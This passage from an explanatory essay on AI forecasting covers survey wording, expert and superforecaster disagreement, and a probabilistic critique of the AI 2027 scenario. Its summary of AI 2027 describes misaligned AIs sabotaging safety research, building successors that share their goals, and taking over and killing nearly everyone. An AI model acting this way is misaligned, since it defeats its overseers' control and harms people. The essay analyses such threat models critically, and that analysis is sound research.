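The institute asked this way because nobody can measure objectively whether progress was "rapid", but organisers can count votes in 2030 and reward the people who predicted them best. The researcher first defended calling the results probabilities, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. This defence has some merit, because an expected share of 23% is the chance that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose "rapid". But the figure is still a forecast of opinion, and it mixes uncertainty about AI with expected disagreement over how to describe it.

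By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both its report and its announcement. In the new wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic gave much of the credit to titotal, a blogger who had helped persuade the institute and then published a full explanation of the error.

### Would automated research triple the pace?

Fast takeoff scenarios usually start with AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a small pilot survey about this step. The participants were eight people with experience of AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

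The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute has risen fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be triple the pace.

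| Event | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| The pace triples before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI beats human researchers at month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Above 18% | Below 0.5% |

The second row is a conditional forecast, which shows what evidence would change a forecaster's mind. Supposing that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research, the superforecasters more than doubled their estimate, which brought it close to the experts'. AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks would have changed their estimate little, since many already expected that by 2027. A test of month-long research could therefore settle much of the disagreement about speed.

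Even then, neither group thought a tripling was likely. Both doubted that the supply of computing power could grow much faster, and METR notes that the current pace may already require unsustainable investment. The experts put the chance of a tripling above 50% only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

The two groups were much further apart on severity. The experts' estimates for extreme events were at least 36 times as high as the superforecasters'. These events included global energy use doubling or halving within a year, and a rise in the risk of disasters on the scale of Covid-19. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that the pace of progress had tripled or even increased tenfold, but the gap remained. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AI had matched human abilities in all areas.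 The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst. A likelihood tier for faster AI progress would record only its likelihood, on which the groups nearly agreed, and omit their disagreement about severity.

With eight people, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer can move it a long way. METR calls the results suggestive and warns that some are fragile, because participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. A tripling would fit six years of progress at the old pace into two, which is far milder than a fast takeoff.

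### Extinction estimates that would not converge

The institute had already seen this split between specialists and superforecasters in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where both groups estimated the chance of various disasters and were rewarded for persuading one another. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

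Months of debate barely moved either group. Convergence Analysis quotes the organisers, who said the most puzzling scientific question the tournament had raised was why rational, well-motivated people failed to converge. In a population of 8 billion, the two medians correspond to 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. A planner who used expected loss would give the risk a high priority on either figure, so the disagreement affects how much to spend more than whether to act.

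Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions about AI have since been resolved, and both groups underestimated the speed of progress. The median superforecaster thought an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This is some reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to doubt their extinction forecasts, since a person can underestimate how soon AI will solve hard problems and still be right that people will keep control of it.

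Forecasters have a mixed record on AI. Convergence Analysis cites a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus in which the predictions only narrowly beat chance. Another analysis of the platform was more favorable, but it also found that questions about AI tend to be harder than most.

### Five per cent or one in 15 million

The institute also tested whether the format of a question changes the answers that members of the public give. When asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median respondent said 5%. When respondents had to answer in the form "1 in X" and were given some familiar probabilities for comparison, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The critic of the LEAP survey pointed out that such a gap makes it hard to dismiss worries about wording.

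The percentage answer works out to 400 million expected deaths, and the other to about 530. Extinction would be one of the most urgent problems in the world at the first figure but would rank below many ordinary accidents at the second.

The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the gap. A percentage scale makes 1% feel like a small number, and few people would think of writing 0.000007%. But somebody who has just read the odds of a lightning strike may pick a number near them without giving extinction much more thought, so the lower answer isn't necessarily better. The result suggests that most people had no settled probability in mind before someone asked. Trained forecasters may give more consistent answers, since they work with small probabilities more often.

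The institute's researcher treated this as a problem with measuring very low probabilities, separate from ordinary wording effects, and said that LEAP includes its own tests of both. The LEAP critic cites a large wording effect in a survey by the research group AI Impacts, where the median date for human-level AI shifted by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". Some of that shift may be reasonable, because a job can involve more than its listed tasks.

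Coarse answer scales make the problem worse for rare catastrophes. Kilian's respondents would have ticked "very unlikely" for both a 5% chance and a 1 in 15 million chance. In the 2026 Delphi study, an expert who thought a catastrophe nearly impossible would probably have given it 0 or 1 of the 100 points. One point is 150,000 times as much as 1 in 15 million. The 5% minimum across the 24 risks could come partly from experts who put a few points on "catastrophic" to show that they hadn't ruled it out. Researchers could check by asking a random half of the panel for odds in the form "1 in X", with common and rare events for comparison.

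## AI 2027: a detailed takeoff story and its probability

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, tells the story of an AI takeoff almost month by month, in much more detail than the few sentences of a survey question. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises with hundreds of people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

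### From automated coding to superintelligence

Lifland went through the plot in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Through 2025 and 2026, AI mostly gets better at writing software. By early 2026, its help makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027, the leading American company, which the story calls OpenBrain, comes close to fully automating programming. China then steals the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and is soon only a few months behind.

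The takeoff comes from a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI. In AI 2027 the loop keeps going, and AI advances from automated coding to superintelligence, AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in about a year.

Whether a one-year takeoff counts as fast depends on the scale, and in Kilian's survey it would have counted as moderate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that AI 2027 may even be consistent with a gradual takeoff, because reaching human-level AI soon doesn't mean the next stage comes as a sudden jump.

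As the systems improve, they acquire goals that differ from those their developers intended. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging research into this problem, and someone quits and leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of government officials and company staff then votes on whether to keep racing China or slow down, and the story branches depending on the vote.

In the race ending, the AIs build successors that share their goals. Companies and governments hand them more and more decisions, and in 2028 robots start building more robots. The United States and China agree to end their rivalry by running a merged AI on special chips, without realising that both countries' systems are misaligned. By 2030 the AIs can survive without people, and they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer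 way of building AI. The switch works, although nobody has time to make sure.

The podcast's host believed the authors considered the race ending more likely, and Lifland didn't dispute it. Lifland said they wrote a second ending partly because a single one might have made them look more confident than they were. They had also tried to write a good ending in which humanity had plenty of time to solve the problem, but couldn't find a believable way for the great powers to allow it.

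### Most likely year or median?

The authors never gave a probability for the whole story. Lifland said they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, but admitted they hadn't worked out exactly what that meant. On the largest questions, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement, they tried to write what they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For instance, the AIs in the story come to value things that are useful for almost any goal as ends in themselves. Lifland recalled giving that outcome "maybe 10% or 20%".

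When the team started writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2027, meaning he thought there was an even chance it would arrive by about then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, but the team kept the story's original dates because changing them would have taken a lot of work. Lifland said everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the single most likely.

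The most likely year for an event can come well before the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 14% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 9% in 2030, and leaves the other 44% for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The forecaster could honestly put 2027 in a title while believing there was a 79% chance that human-level AI wouldn't arrive by the end of that year.

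AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two lead forecasters' median dates for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they gave the estimate | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
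| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

When AI 2027 was published, Lifland's median forecast for AI that could match experts at everything was 2031, four years after the date in the title. Two versions of the team's model put the first superhuman coder in 2027 and 2028, but he chose 2030, partly because he thought the model might be wrong in ways he couldn't identify. He then added a year for AI to progress from superhuman coding to that broader ability.

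Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. The AI Futures Project objected that the reports had compared the old most likely year with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half. The group also said it had never been confident about 2027, and it added a paragraph to the foreword of AI 2027 to make this clear.

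The authors are partly responsible for the confusion. In The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a column published the day after the scenario, Kokotajlo predicted AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". Few readers would guess from this that he thought it would probably take longer. In contrast, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as last time", referring to a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that had held up well.

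### Grading the story so far

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the median date for fully automated coding roughly three to five years later than the group's April model had. Most of that shift came from better modeling of how AI speeds up AI research, rather than from slow AI progress.

Estimates later moved slightly the other way. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), events have progressed at about 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace. The forecasters use this to adjust the date of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the scenario puts that about 20 months after publication, it would take 27 months at 75% of the pace and 33 months at 60%, which match the two dates Kokotajlo gives, mid-2027 and early 2028.

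The forecasters also extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a speed-up of about 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in a little over four doublings, or 21 months. If the present speed-up is only 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest credible value, the same calculation gives 44 months.

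That starting figure is hard to measure. Kokotajlo's estimate draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about four times, and he concedes that they probably overestimate it. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

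Parts of the story are not on schedule. The forecasters judge their early 2026 chapter on coding automation "very on-point" and their mid-2026 chapter more of a miss. In the mid-2026 chapter, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and tries hard to acquire computing power, but the forecasters have seen no sign of either. They also think leading AI companies are less secure than the story assumed. Their largest error was on public attention to AI, though they suspect they picked a poor survey to measure it. They are grading their own predictions, and the pace they calculate depends on which measures they include and how they combine them.

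Even if every AI 2027 prediction so far had come true, that would be only weak evidence about the severe part of the story, because the takeoff, the vote and the takeover have yet to happen. RCP8.5's early match with real emissions had the same limitation. Suppose the events of 2025 and 2026 had an 80% chance of happening in a world heading for a fast takeoff and a 60% chance in a world heading for a slow one. Someone who gave the fast takeoff a 20% chance beforehand should now give it 25%.

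The 2026 forecasts also apply only if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Headlines are likely to omit this condition. Under it, Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. The unconditional chance should be lower, and how much lower depends on politics.

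### Ten steps at 90% each

If a story has ten steps, and each is 90% likely once all the steps before it have happened, the whole story has a 35% chance of coming true (0.9^10). With 20 such steps, the chance is 12%. For a ten-step story to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability of over 93%, and few forecasters are that confident in their predictions about AI in 2027.

AI 2027 has far more than ten steps, and at least one of them is much less likely than 90%. If ten steps are each 90% likely, the whole story has a probability of about 35%. If one of those steps is replaced with the story's account of the AIs' goals, at 10 to 20%, that probability falls to between 4 and 8%. So a story this detailed can't be "probable" in the sense of the futures cone, even if it is right about every large trend. The same is true of an equally detailed story in which AI progress stalls.

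Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Many events in AI 2027 make others more likely. For example, the theft of the weights intensifies the race, which makes a vote against slowing down more likely. If a critic estimates each step as though nothing else had happened, the product may be much too low. If two events each have a 50% chance and always occur together, the chance of both is 50%, but multiplying their separate chances gives 25%.

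Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't produce a typical future. On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something very strange happens. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave out such events every month, yet the chance of at least one over two years is 52%. Lifland thought AI 2027 probably contained too few strange events, but each one would have given critics an improbable detail to attack.

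### One story and the class it belongs to

The exact story in AI 2027 has a low probability, but a fast takeoff is more likely because it is a class of scenarios that includes many other stories. The lead company could be Chinese, the model weights could stay secure, there might be no leaked memo, or the takeoff could happen in 2031.

Suppose only three of the ten steps are essential to a fast takeoff: AI automates coding, then the rest of AI research, and the resulting feedback loop speeds up progress despite bottlenecks. At 90% each, the chance of all three is 73%, twice that of the full story. If the other seven steps fail, there is still a fast takeoff, but a different one. These percentages are only illustrative, and a sceptic who gives the third step 10% would put the chance of any fast takeoff at 8%. That sceptic is disputing an essential step, whereas the odds of a leak to a newspaper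 don't affect the chance of a fast takeoff.

A fast takeoff occurs in both endings, but everybody dies in only one, so the takeoff and the catastrophe need separate probabilities. Finding the biological weapon far-fetched does little to lower the estimated risk, since Lifland considers the outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything, with the weapon as just one way it could happen. A critic would do better to dispute that people would hand over so much control, or that the AIs would be misaligned, because far more of the possible routes to catastrophe depend on those claims.

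### What detail does to forecasters' judgement

People often get this arithmetic backwards, including professional forecasters. In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. They published the results in 1983 in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland would both happen that year.

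The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and the suspension together. The two together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, since every future with both events includes the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern for a 30% fall in American oil consumption, where the estimate was 0.22% for the fall alone and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

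Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted himself, and the experiment can't show which estimate was wrong. Mentioning the invasion may have made an unlikely story feel real. It may also have reminded people of a route to the suspension that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was too low. A detailed scenario could affect readers either way. Researchers could run the same test on AI 2027 by asking half a panel for the chance of superintelligence by a certain date and the other half for the chance of a stolen model, an arms race and superintelligence by that date.

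In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes exercises in which experts considered the futures of Canada and Japan. They started with broad possibilities, such as Quebec leaving Canada or staying, and then considered more specific ways each could come about. As they imagined each path, they found it more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive alternatives added up to more than one. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock calls foxes, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but they were also more willing to entertain each new story.

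Planners can easily check whether someone's probabilities for rival futures add up to more than 100% and, if so, scale them down, as with the takeoff scores in Kilian's survey. If the probabilities for three rival futures add up to 125%, a planner who doesn't scale them will overstate every expected loss by a quarter. This correction assumes that the exercise inflated all three equally, which it may not have if one story was much better written. It also requires rival futures to compare, so it can't be applied to the estimate of someone who has read only AI 2027.

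### Is the detail worth it?

Lifland argues for detail mainly because people had long talked about AI takeover without working out what it would look like. A concrete story gives critics something to disagree with and helps those who agree decide what to work on. According to Sarma and colleagues, proponents think such a scenario forces critics to say which steps they find implausible, while sceptics reply that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. The arithmetic supports the sceptics on whether this story will happen, but the story can still help find the steps on which people disagree.

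Detail also makes a scenario checkable. The forecasters could admit they were wrong about China because they had written down what China would do and when. A vaguer prediction that "competition will intensify" would have been almost impossible to disprove. Lifland's inability to write a robustly safe ending was also informative, because it showed how much governments would have to do to bring one about. But it is weak evidence that no such ending exists, because it also reflects what one small team could imagine.

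Readers can mistake vividness for likelihood, and AI 2027 is meant to be vivid. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which is close to a description of the effect Tversky and Kahneman measured. The second ending and the notes about uncertainty are honest attempts to counteract this effect. But both endings share the same takeoff and the same year, so they don't let readers compare a fast takeoff with a slow one. A third story of equal quality, in which the feedback loop dies out, would have counteracted the effect more.

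Critics have also questioned whether AI would progress as smoothly as such stories describe. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist quoted in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, said that many people had pushed back their timelines as they realised how "jagged" AI performance was, meaning excellent at some tasks and poor at others. This unevenness could delay a takeoff if AI research depends on tasks that AI does poorly.

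Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that AI risk scenarios leave out too much of society. He mainly criticizes stories in which people lose power gradually, but part of the criticism also applies to AI 2027. He thinks such scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but neglect the opposition, conflict and changes of mind that might stop them. AI 2027 does have a whistleblower and a vote, though people put up little effective resistance after the vote to race. Adding a protest movement might make the story more realistic, but it would also make that exact story less probable, because one more thing would have to happen.

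Sarma and colleagues review surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power and scenarios such as AI 2027. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. They rate specific timeline predictions as a weak signal because nobody has a track record of predicting human-level AI, and they want independent teams to test the influential forecasting models. In the meantime, they suggest that planners use forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools" instead of arguing over exact odds. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan because it is plausible, consequential and demanding, without first agreeing on its probability.

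This is a sensible use of AI 2027, which could show a government that it has no procedure for a stolen model or for an AI that sabotages safety research. The scenario is less useful for setting budgets. The review itself gives arguments against putting too much weight on short timelines, including that they divert money and attention from present problems and that badly designed rules could do harm. Weighing those drawbacks against a catastrophe requires at least a rough probability for scenarios like AI 2027 as a class.

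The review also says that the difference between 2027 and 2030 has limited practical consequence. That is probably true for deciding whether to begin preparing. But the review warns elsewhere that many preparations wouldn't be ready in time on the shortest timelines, and a testing laboratory that takes three years to build would be ready for 2030 but not for 2027. The review therefore recommends that planners reassess after specific events, such as AI completing software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research. Either event would be a warning of a fast takeoff, whether or not anybody had stolen a model first.
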